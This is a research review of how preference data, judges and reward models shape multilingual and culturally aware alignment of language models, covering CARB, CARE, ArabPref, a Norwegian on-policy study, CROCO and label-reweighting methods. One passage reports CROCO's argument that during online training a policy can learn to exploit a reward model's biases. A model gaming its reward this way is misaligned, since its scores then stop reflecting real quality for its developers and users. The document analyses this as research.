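The CARB team's remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write down criteria that fit the culture before it compares two responses. For the funeral question, the criteria might include whether a response mentions the envelope. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge in two ways. It gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for criteria that make the correct verdict more likely:

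$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \log P(j \mid x, c) - \log P(j \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its two responses, $c$ is the written criteria and $j$ is the correct verdict. If the verdict is several tokens long, the method averages over them. If the criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict from 0.5 to 0.8, the bonus is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. Criteria that sound plausible but don't change this probability get no bonus.

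On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge from 62.6% to 78.8%, while the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 76.0%. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 84.3%. The trained judges' judgments also depended more on cultural content and less on wording.

Much of the improvement, however, came from the training data, which included HelpSteer3, CARE and pairs the researchers put together themselves. When they used the same data with RM-R1, an existing method for training judges that reason, a judge of the same size reached 75.5%, so Think-as-Locals itself added about three points. The gain on M-RewardBench was also about three points, from 77.1% to 80.4%.

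### Whose values do the labels reflect?

The best-known evidence that alignment moves models towards American opinions dates from 2024 and covers models that are now very old. Ryan and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B before and after alignment, using 245 survey questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Nigeria, Brazil, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each country, they measured how closely the model's distribution of answers matched the respondents'.

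Before alignment, Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians, and afterwards 4.5 points more. For China, the gap grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2 initially agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but after alignment it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. The other aligned models moved in similar directions. The gaps for Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little.

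These shifts are small, and preference pairs may not have caused them. Alignment also includes fine-tuning on example answers, and in another of the team's tests, most of the disparity between dialects came from that stage. The models had to guess a secret word from a conversation between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training changed the results far less.

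Ryan and colleagues also tested the Starling reward model directly. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the model score every country as an answer. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries. Among 21 countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the Americans' ranking.

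The language model trained with this reward model did not acquire these preferences. Its ranking of countries remained close to those of other models built on Mistral. This is probably because the training prompts rarely involved opinions about countries, so the reward model's preferences on the subject had almost no effect.

If that is right, prompts determine which of a labeller's biases reach the policy. Adding questions about local customs and opinions, as CARE did, should improve a model's knowledge, but if an English-centred judge labels the answers, those questions can also pass the judge's values to the model.

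Newer judges do have such values. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that lean opposite ways on items from the World Values Survey, which polls people in more than 100 countries. Six judges and reward models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose between the answers without any information about the user. All six preferred answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. Overall, they favoured secular values and, less strongly, preferred self-expression to economic and physical security.

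Only 29% of about 94,000 survey respondents shared that combination of secular and self-expression values, while 41% held traditional values and put security first. The prompts were in English, so the same judges might choose differently in Arabic or Indonesian. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces such biases to pretraining, before any preference training, which would mean that better labels alone can't remove them from a reward model.

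Telling the judge about the user helps, but not enough. With a full profile of the user's values and preferred style, the best model chose the right answer about 75% of the time. When the profile contained only the relevant facts, accuracy was above 99%. The judges evidently can apply another person's values, but are worse at identifying which ones matter. When the user's values and preferred style favored different answers, the judges usually chose the one in the preferred style.

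### Harm that locals recognise

Aakanksha and colleagues asked native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and mark each as global or local. A question about how many detergent pods would be fatal is global because people anywhere would recognise the danger, while the Badjao question is local. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

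Native speakers supplied only the initial prompts for the preference pairs. The team took 100 prompts per language, half of them local, and had Cohere's Command R+ rephrase them to make more. Command R+ and a 35-billion-parameter Aya 23 model answered the prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The team mixed the resulting 5,457 pairs with 30,000 general ones and trained an early version of the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 on the mix in six languages, first by fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then with DPO.

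The training reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 64% and to local ones by 60%, according to GPT-4. In French, however, harmful answers to local prompts became more common. The training also improved general answers, which beat the original model's 71% of the time.

The researchers then varied which safety pairs they included. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 classified as harmful. The figures for the original model were calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

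| Safety pairs in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 26 | about 36 |
| Global harms only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local harms only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Local pairs worked best for both kinds of harm. The reason is unclear, but a model may learn to refuse global prompts by spotting words like "suicide", whereas refusing local prompts requires interpreting what the request means. The result suggests that developers can use a modest number of prompts from native speakers to improve safety well beyond the cases those prompts describe.

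However, GPT-4 missed much of the harm that native annotators found. The annotators called 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 called 30.8% harmful. After training, these figures fell sharply to 30.5% and 14.4%, but the annotators still found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 had also labelled the training pairs, so any harm it couldn't recognise was missing from the training signal as well as from the score. The published comparison doesn't separate local from global prompts, so it doesn't show whether the harm GPT-4 missed was mainly cultural.

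Later reward models did best on the safety part of CARB. This is only partly reassuring, because CARB's safety questions come from collections of toxic text, which may contain few harms as local as the one in the Badjao question.

### Is language a good stand-in for culture?

All of these projects sort people mainly by language, which is arguably a poor guide to culture. CARB groups the cultures of Spain and Mexico under "Spanish", and those of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan under "Arabic". In CARE, two raters provided the main judgments for the whole Arab world.

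Liang and colleagues' dataset, ArabPref, covers all 22 countries of the Arab League and shows how much preferred answers can differ among countries that share a language. On alcohol, they range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, through permission in certain venues in Jordan, to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. The answers advise couples against holding hands in Egypt and Syria but treat it as acceptable in Lebanon and in Tunisian cities. A preference label can therefore be right for a user in Beirut but wrong for one in Riyadh, even if both wrote the same Arabic sentence.

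CARE's high agreement between raters doesn't answer this objection. The team left out sensitive and controversial topics on purpose, so the raters mostly saw questions on which people in a culture agree.

One possible remedy is to name the country in the prompt, as ArabPref does. Its 31,060 training pairs, half in Arabic and half in English, each describe a preferred and a discouraged behaviour in one country. GPT-4o scored the cultural fit of Jais's Arabic answers at 3.40 out of 5 before training, 3.36 after DPO on CARE and 4.24 after DPO on ArabPref. But on the multiple-choice questions in Arabic, ArabPref raised Jais's accuracy by only 0.8 points, while CARE raised it by 6.2. The country-specific pairs may have taught Jais more about writing answers that sound suitable than about which custom belongs to which country.

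Synthetic pairs about individual countries also need checking. Liang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn English sources, such as travel blogs and embassy advice, into pairs. Native reviewers, nearly all living in the country concerned, rejected 15.25% of the English candidate pairs. The paper describes this review for the test pairs, but if the training pairs didn't go through it, about one in seven may describe a norm that local people would dispute.

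Another reply is that language still matters, even if it doesn't determine which culture a model reflects. *NepPlural* (2026) cites earlier work in which the language of the prompt affected how well models reproduced different countries' survey answers. In CARE, models generally did better on cultural questions in the native language than in English, especially on proverbs and slang. But in ArabPref, the recent model GPT-5.4 answered 79.2% of the questions correctly in English and 75.9% in Arabic, and the smaller models also did better in English. The questions began as English text, which may explain the difference.

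The answers to some questions about a culture shouldn't depend on the language of the question. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) trains models to answer such questions consistently. It asks a model the same multiple-choice question in several languages and treats the majority answer as correct. In any language where the model answered differently, the majority answer becomes the chosen response and the model's original answer becomes the rejected one. The method needs no human labels, but it relies on the majority being right. If a model repeats an English misconception about Egypt in English, French and German and answers correctly only in Arabic, the training would teach it to reject the correct answer.

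Values need a different approach because there is often no single correct answer, even within one country. *PLURAL* (2026) trains a model with DPO on synthetic preferences about values, then compares the model's open-ended answers with country profiles from GLOBE, a separate study of more than 17,300 managers in 62 societies. Testing against a separate study is sensible because a model could otherwise do well by memorising one survey.

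When a prompt names no country, the best response may describe how the answer varies. CARE's reference answer on whether Chinese people like stinky tofu says that some do and many don't, and mentions where it is most popular. A labeller has to rate this answer above a confident yes. GPT-4.1 Mini might fail to do so, since it preferred more confident answers in Ghate and colleagues' tests.

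## Does it help if the model being trained writes the candidates itself?

If the model being trained writes both responses in a preference pair, the label can't reflect which model or translation system a response came from. In a Norwegian experiment, training a model on its own responses kept its writing more fluent than training it on translations did. But this training can't teach a model wording that it never uses, and there is only weak evidence that a model's own responses lead to better answers than another model's.

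### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose, as before, that a labeller's score is a response's quality plus an offset for its source. Two more terms make the picture more realistic:

$$s(y) = q(y) + b\,t(y) + d_{\ell(y)} + c\,f(y)$$

The first two terms are the same as before. The new ones are $d_{\ell(y)}$, the labeller's offset for the response's language, and $f(y)$, a style feature such as informality, which the labeller rewards with weight $c$.

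When the policy writes both responses directly in German, both offsets are the same for the two responses, so they cancel:

$$s(y_1) - s(y_2) = q(y_1) - q(y_2) + c\,[f(y_1) - f(y_2)]$$

A reward model that scores all German text three points too low will therefore label German pairs exactly as it would without that bias.

The same holds for reinforcement learning methods such as RLOO, which score each response relative to others for the same prompt. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 is a partial exception. If it scores German so low that most responses get a 1, the scores no longer show real differences in quality.

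Style varies even among a policy's own samples, so the style term stays in the formula. A judge biased toward English conventions may still prefer a note that begins "Hallo Mark" to one that begins "Sehr geehrter Herr Vogt".

Picking the extremes from a large sample widens the gap in style as well as quality. Suppose quality and informality vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the labeller gives informality half the weight of quality. A developer samples 64 responses, chooses the one with the highest score and rejects one that scores two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen response will on average be about 3.9 standard deviations better than the rejected one, but also about 1.9 more informal.

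Flaws that every sample shares cancel too, and those that nearly every sample shares are almost as hard to remove. Suppose a Swedish policy writes the idiomatic *Jag tycker om att rita* ("I like drawing") 1% of the time and the literal *Jag njuter av att rita* the rest of the time. A set of eight samples will include the idiomatic version about 8% of the time, and a set of 64 about 47% of the time. Even when the idiomatic version appears, the labeller still has to prefer it.

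This is a realistic worry for small models, which often favoured translated wording in Kunz and colleagues' Swedish test.

### A Norwegian model trained on its own responses

The best test of the idea is *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, by David Samuel and three colleagues at the University of Oslo. They aimed to align a model in Norwegian Bokmål without training it on any translated responses.

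They started from NorMistral 11B, a version of Mistral Nemo that had been through further pretraining on Norwegian. It wrote good Norwegian but didn't yet know how to answer a user. To teach it the format of a conversation, they fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English examples. The rest of the training was reinforcement learning in Norwegian. At each step the policy wrote eight responses to each of 128 translated prompts, and a judge gave every response a score $r$ from 1 to 10. The update used each score relative to the others for the same prompt:

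$$A(y_i) = \frac{r(y_i) - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training made responses with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. If the judge scored all eight responses one point lower, every $A$ would stay the same, provided no score hit the bottom of the scale.

The judge was the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, whose Norwegian is poor. The team chose it so that the policy couldn't have picked up its fluency from the judge. For each prompt, the judge also saw a human-written English answer. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length. Fluency wasn't a named criterion, though the judge did have to consider whether the text was easy to read. It could give an English reply to a Norwegian prompt at most 2 out of 10.

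For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same model, after its English stage, on Norwegian translations of the human-written answers. Tower-Plus, a translation model with 72 billion parameters, produced the translations.

Five native speakers then compared the two models and Mistral Nemo. Each model answered 100 prompts written by Norwegians, which gave 300 pairs of responses, and each annotator spent 15 to 20 hours choosing the more fluent response in each pair. Counting ties as half a win, the on-policy model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model trained on translations. Without that adjustment, it won roughly 51%, tied about 33% and lost about 16%. Against Mistral Nemo, its own judge, it won 91.8%.

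The model trained on translations was also fairly fluent, apart from occasional traces of English. Partway through training, it began a description of the Eurovision Song Contest with *Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision …* ("First held in 1956, Eurovision is …"). This opening is ordinary in English but sounds almost ungrammatical in Norwegian.

The two models differed in training method as well as in who wrote their training text. One learned from a judge's scores and the other by copying answers. The team didn't train a model to copy its own best answers, or use reinforcement learning or DPO on another model's text, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the on-policy responses and how much from the training method.

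### Does the judge have to write well?

The Oslo team built an automatic fluency scorer so they could test more judges without hiring annotators each time. They trained it on learners' sentences paired with corrected versions, and on native sentences paired with back-translations. When the annotators had agreed on which of two responses was more fluent, the scorer picked the same one 85.5% of the time. The table gives its scores, out of 100, for eight judges and for the policies trained with them.

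| Judge | Judge's fluency | Policy's fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.067, but with only eight judges, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7 could produce that figure. The ranges are more convincing, since the judges' fluency varied by 45 points while the policies' varied by about 2.

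All eight judges understood Norwegian, though. They answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test. A developer working in Bodo or Bashkir may have to use a judge that barely understands the responses, and this experiment doesn't cover that case.

### A little translated data

The first stage of training affected the final policy's fluency. When the team translated the 1,000 English examples into Norwegian before using them, fluency was 91.0 instead of 94.2, even though the policy learned only from its own writing afterwards. The cancellation argument predicts this result. Once translationese has spread through all of a policy's samples, comparing them with one another does little to remove it, especially if the judge doesn't check for it.

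The loss is small, and its exact size is uncertain. Changing the judge moved the score by up to 2.1 points, and going through the English examples four times instead of once lowered it by 1.4. The scorer had also learned to penalise back-translated text specifically. But Kunz's Swedish results also show a loss, with the preference for idiomatic wording falling early in tuning on translated instructions.

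Better translation reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Models fine-tuned entirely on translated answers had fluency scores ranging from 68.2 with a small OPUS translation model to 85.7 with Tower-Plus. Every policy in the table above scored higher than 85.7.

The method depends on a base model that is already fluent. NorMistral's score rose from 87.5 to about 93 in the first 50 steps of reinforcement learning, but mainly because the model stopped answering some prompts in English. The team concludes that on-policy training preserves fluency but can't suddenly teach it. Norwegian has only about five million speakers, but researchers had already pretrained a good model for it, which many languages with far more speakers lack.

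The experiment also didn't test whether responses suited the culture. The training prompts were translations, the judge compared each response with an English answer, and the annotators were told to ignore whether the content was correct or complete. A response that recommended an American custom in perfect Norwegian could have done well with both the judge and the annotators.

### CROCO and the 64 responses

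The Oslo team worked with one language and a judge proficient in it. In *CROCO* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues tried on-policy training in several languages, with a reward model whose preference data was all in English. They reasoned that DPO uses only the gap between two scores, so the reward model has to rank responses correctly within each language, but its scores don't need to be comparable across languages.

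They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two policies, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, each wrote 64 responses to every prompt in every language, including English. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them all. The response with the highest score became the chosen one, and the rejected one followed a less obvious rule:

$$y_r = \arg\min_{y}\,\big|R(y) - (\mu - 2\sigma)\big|$$

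Here $R(y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 6, the rule selects a response with a score near −2, so it would choose one that scored −1.5 over one that scored −9. Earlier work on English found that this works better than choosing the lowest-scoring response.

The examples in the paper suggest that such pairs mostly teach a model to stay on topic. The rejected response to a question about a drain plug, for instance, drifted into self-driving vehicles. A difference that large has little to do with whether a sentence sounds like natural German or like a translation.

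The researchers trained each policy on one language at a time and on all seven together. If Skywork scores a language higher or lower by a constant amount, that offset cancels in the single-language sets because both responses in a pair are in the same language. It may not cancel in the combined set, which includes pairs whose responses are in different languages, according to the appendices. But Skywork's average scores differed so little between these languages that this can't have changed many labels. The language of the prompt mattered more. When it matched the language of the rejected response, training rewarded answering in the wrong language, and EuroLLM's scores fell in six of the seven languages, by as much as 4.7 points in French.

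### Small gains on tests, larger ones with a judge

The table shows EuroLLM's average scores on EuroEval, a set of reading, knowledge, reasoning and grammar tests, and how those scores changed after each kind of training. The last column is for training on pairs that the smaller Aya model wrote.

| Language | Before | Fine-tuned on translated answers | DPO, own responses, one language | DPO, own responses, all languages | DPO, Aya's responses, all languages |
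|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | −8.5 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | 47.4 | −3.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | 56.8 | −3.9 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −4.8 | −1.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | 52.2 | −6.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −9.9 | +3.6 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Fine-tuning on translated answers in all languages together clearly did harm, and DPO on the model's own responses avoided it. But training on the model's own text doesn't alone explain the difference. When the researchers fine-tuned EuroLLM on the best of its own 64 responses, with no rejected response, its scores still fell in five of the seven single-language runs. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate forty times higher than DPO's. Although the researchers chose both rates after trying several, larger updates could still account for some of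 the forgetting.

The Aya model's scores hardly changed, with no difference larger than 0.6 points. The paper reports gains in 11 of its 14 settings, but its table lists only seven.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their method beat MAPO and implicit cross-lingual rewarding, the two methods that use English as a reference. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the researchers tested models that the earlier teams had released, with 13 and 8 billion parameters, and never applied either method to EuroLLM or Aya. The 6.7-point loss they report for MAPO in Spanish is the gap between EuroLLM and a different model, which was trained with a method designed for maths.

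On open-ended prompts, the gains look larger but depend on the judge. The table gives length-corrected win rates for each policy after DPO in all languages, against the same model before DPO.

| Language | EuroLLM: Qwen3.6 as judge | EuroLLM: Magistral | Aya: Qwen3.6 | Aya: Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
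| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |

EuroLLM improved in every language according to both judges, so the gain is probably real. Aya's average win rate is 61.0% with Qwen3.6 as the judge but only 51.8% with Magistral. Magistral's weakness in some languages can't fully explain this gap, because its lowest win rate for Aya is in English.

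The improvement is also modest compared with the gap between EuroLLM and a better model, Gemma 3 12B. Before training, EuroLLM won only 10% to 17% of comparisons with Gemma, depending on the language. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the largest gain from DPO was 4.9 points, in Dutch, while the win rate in Italian fell by about 2 points.

The researchers also tested four smaller languages, Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. The trained EuroLLM beat the model it started from in all four, and it narrowed the gap to Gemma 3 in Galician and Maltese. No native speakers read the responses in any language, so *CROCO*, unlike the Norwegian study, doesn't show whether the writing became more natural.

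### Did it matter that the responses were the model's own?

*CROCO* concludes that the gains require on-policy data. The main evidence is in the last two columns of the EuroEval table, which show a small difference. Averaged over the seven languages, EuroLLM gained about 0.4 points from its own responses and 0.2 from Aya's, and in Danish it gained more from Aya's.

The single-language runs are also inconclusive. The model gained an average of 0.7 points from its own responses and 0.1 from Aya's, but Italian accounts for the whole difference. The Italian average rests on only three tests and varies widely. It rose by 7.3 points when the prompts matched the rejected response, the setting that did harm nearly everywhere else.

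Aya is also much smaller than EuroLLM, so its responses were probably worse as well as off-policy. The paper argues that the source of the responses, not their quality, explains the gap, but it tested only this combination. Responses from a stronger model such as Gemma 3 would have been a better test, because if EuroLLM still learned more from its own responses, quality couldn't explain the gap.

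The language of the pairs also mattered less than one might expect. When EuroLLM was trained only on its English responses, it scored higher in Danish and Spanish than when it was trained on responses in those languages. It scored slightly lower in German, French and Dutch, and much lower in Italian. This fits the idea that the model mainly learned general habits from the pairs, such as staying on topic.

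### Why do the studies disagree about online training?

On-policy pairs can come from the model as it was before training, as in *CROCO*'s main experiment, or from the model as it changes during training, which is called online training. Dang and colleagues found online training better than offline DPO on every mixture of languages they tested, but Zhang and colleagues found no benefit. In Danish, offline DPO raised EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, while online DPO kept it within 0.2 points of its starting value.

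The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Dang and colleagues | *CROCO* |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the offline pairs | Command and Command R+ | The policy before training |
| Online method | RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | Online DPO, 16 responses per prompt |
| Policy at the start | Aya 23, no preference training | EuroLLM-9B, already post-trained |
| Languages tested | 23 | Danish |
| Measure | A judge's choice between open-ended answers | Scores on seven Danish tests |

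The first row matters most for deciding who should write the candidates. Dang and colleagues switched to the policy's own text when they went online, whereas both versions in *CROCO* used it. Dang and colleagues may therefore have measured the benefit of on-policy responses, and *CROCO* may have measured how little refreshing them adds.

The difference in measures alone could explain the disagreement. Dang and colleagues also ran exam and maths tests, and online training did no better on them. On translated exam questions, Aya 23 scored 48.2% before preference training, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On maths problems, the scores were 36.6%, 36.1% and 35.1%. Online training showed a clear advantage only when a judge compared written answers, a comparison that *CROCO*'s online experiment didn't include.

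*CROCO*'s online run also had fewer responses to choose from, 16 instead of 64, so the best and worst scores are closer together. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrinks from about 4.3 standard deviations to 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their reward model is separate from the policy, and they argue that online training lets the policy learn to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set. This danger is real and may have ruined Dang and colleagues' largest online run. But Dang and colleagues' reward model and the Oslo team's judge were also separate from the policy, and both teams got good results online. Exploitation would also be more likely to lower the Danish scores than to leave them unchanged. *CROCO* itself calls the result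 suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method.

### When the policy itself is English-centred

The cancellation argument assumes that all the responses are in the same language, but an English-centred policy may not produce such responses. If it answers some Ukrainian prompts in English, and the English answers are better, language becomes another feature that varies among its samples, and training will reward answering in English.

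*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models on translated maths problems, rewarding only correct answers, and measured how many of the words in their reasoning were in the prompt's language.

| Policy and language | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Words in that language before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 0.3 |
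| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 62.0 | 69.4 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, Chinese | 25.5 | 59.8 | 75.8 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, Japanese | 7.2 | 52.6 | 86.2 | 2.3 |

OLMo 2, which had trained mostly on English, switched almost entirely to English in every language the researchers tried. The other two models switched in some languages but not others. The switch grows because a few samples happen to be in English and are right more often, so each update makes English more likely in the next group. Harder problems speed this up. Qwen's output on school arithmetic was 94.0% Korean words, but the figure dropped to 14.5% when the researchers added more difficult problems.

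A reward for staying in the right language almost completely prevented the switch to English in Ukrainian, but it lowered accuracy somewhat. *GRPO Beyond English* reports an average loss of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, with larger losses in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The Oslo team's cap on scores for English replies serves the same purpose as this reward.

Such a reward works only if the policy already uses the language sometimes. The same paper applied it only where at least 2.5% of the policy's initial reasoning was in the language. At that rate, about 18% of groups of eight samples contain at least one in that language, which is evidently enough to start from.

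All this concerns reasoning, and many users won't care if a model reasons in English as long as it answers in Ukrainian. But the same process can favour any English habit that raises a response's score, including habits a language filter can't detect, such as the order of points in a letter.

Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the language in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*. They had the policy answer each question in several languages and compared the answers with one another, while a second component learned which languages were worth trying. They report consistent gains in multilingual performance. Mixing languages makes the samples more varied, but language offsets no longer cancel out. This may be worthwhile when a model knows a fact in one language and not in another. It is riskier for tone, because a judge's preference for English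 would directly affect the labels.

If an English-centred policy writes correct but stilted Swedish, training can make it more natural only if the policy sometimes produces natural wording and the reward explicitly favours it. Whitehouse and colleagues built such a reward by training a judge on native speakers' ratings of fluency, tone and local knowledge in 47 language varieties, then used it to train Qwen3-4B. Human raters confirmed that the policy's responses had improved, but model judges overstated the gain by 0.6 points.

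## Can flawed preference pairs be filtered, reweighted or repaired?

Filtering and reweighting can reduce the harm from random labelling errors, but they can also worsen a judge's bias because they rely most on the labels the judge gave most confidently. Several newer methods use English responses or internal signals from the model being trained to build better pairs. These methods raise scores in many languages, but their evaluations did not include native speakers comparing the finished models' answers, so it is unclear how much the writing improved.

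### Why confidence can mislead

Suppose a developer has 100 German preference pairs, 20 of them mislabeled, and weights each pair by the gap between the judge's two scores. If the errors are random and happen on close calls, the 80 correct pairs might have a gap of 2 points each and the 20 mislabeled pairs a gap of 0.5. The correct pairs then have a total weight of 160 and the mislabeled pairs 10, so the mislabeled share drops from 20% to about 6%. Discarding every pair with a gap below 1 would remove all the mislabeled pairs.

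Now suppose all 20 errors come from a judge that always scores "Hi Mark" 4 points above *Herr Vogt*. The same weighting gives the wrong labels a total weight of 80, against 160 for the correct ones, so their share rises to 33%. Discarding pairs with small gaps removes none of these errors, and keeping only pairs with gaps above 3 leaves only the errors.

Human labels have the same problem. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label error, but a reward model is likely to learn a consistent shift in one direction.

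*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) measured the difference in simulations with a known true preference. Its method, RW-DPO, starts with ordinary DPO and then lowers the weight of pairs whose labels the trained model strongly contradicts. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses the label. The table shows averages over datasets with 10% to 40% of labels flipped. The angle measures how far the learned preference differs in direction from the true one, and the overall error also includes mistakes about the preference's strength.

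| Training | Random flips: overall error | Angle | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature: overall error | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 16% | 9° | 17% | 9° |
| DPO | 63% | 22° | 67% | 34° |
| RW-DPO | 38% | 22° | 53% | 32° |

RW-DPO reduced the overall error under random flips without changing the angle, so it mostly restored the strength of the preference that the flips had weakened. When the flips depended on a feature, as they do with a biased judge, the model learned a more distorted preference. RW-DPO corrected little of this, though it had the smallest angle of all the corrections tested.

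Wrong labels on close calls are also very hard to identify. If a label has a 50% chance of having been flipped, even someone who knew the true strength $d$ of the preference would misjudge whether it was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That probability is 38% when $|d|$ is 0.5 and 2% when $|d|$ is 4. A developer can still discard all the close calls, but these probably include most pairs in which both responses are readable and one sounds more natural.

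Luo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They compared each model with one trained with DPO on the original labels. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the DPO model won 34.5% of comparisons and the RW-DPO model won 55.1%. RW-DPO also won 52.8% when no labels were flipped, so either the original labels contained errors or some of the benefit has another source. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others. This experiment didn't include biased labels.

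### CAPO and the policy's own confidence

CAPO (November 2025) applies a similar idea to several languages. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, argue that DPO ignores the relative size of two rewards. A lead of one point should count for more when the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2 than when they are 5 and 4, and the scale can vary between languages because some split words into more tokens. Their loss drops the reference model and adds a ratio:

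$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,(u - v) + \alpha\,\frac{u}{v}\right)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. The tests used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$. The paper describes the ratio as a measure of confidence that grows when the policy clearly favours the chosen response.

The printed formula does the opposite, because log-probabilities are negative. Suppose the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −25. The ratio is 0.8, the expression in brackets is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1, and the loss is about 0.12. If the two values are swapped, so that the policy favours the rejected response, the ratio rises to 1.25, the expression is −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0, and the loss is about 0.13. Ranking the pair wrongly therefore barely changes the loss, whereas without the ratio it would raise the loss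 from 0.47 to 0.97.

The ratio is close to 1 for nearly every pair, so it adds about 2 to the expression regardless of what the policy has learned. This also lowers the loss from the start of training, so CAPO's lower training loss is weak evidence of better learning.

The training pairs are translations of English sentences into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, with 100 pairs per language. The machine translation is the rejected response, and a person's corrected version is the chosen one. In one German pair, the machine left "turncoat" in English and the editor replaced it with *Verräter*. Labels based on such corrections are more trustworthy than most judges' labels. However, an editor may change nothing, and in another German example from the paper, the chosen and rejected sentences are identical.

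The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the trained model's answers to 80 conversation prompts per language on a scale of 1 to 10. SimPO is another method that doesn't use a reference model.

| Language | Before | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 7.07 |
| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.87 | 7.39 |
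| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 6.72 | 7.40 |
| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.09 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 6.75 | 7.18 |

CAPO had the best average score, 7.40 against 7.09 for DPO, but it made German results worse. A separate test used fixed rules to check whether responses followed instructions. Under its strict scoring, CAPO beat DPO by 6 points in Japanese, and the two were within 2 points of each other in English, French and Spanish. This test avoids a judge's preferences, but it can't measure fluency.

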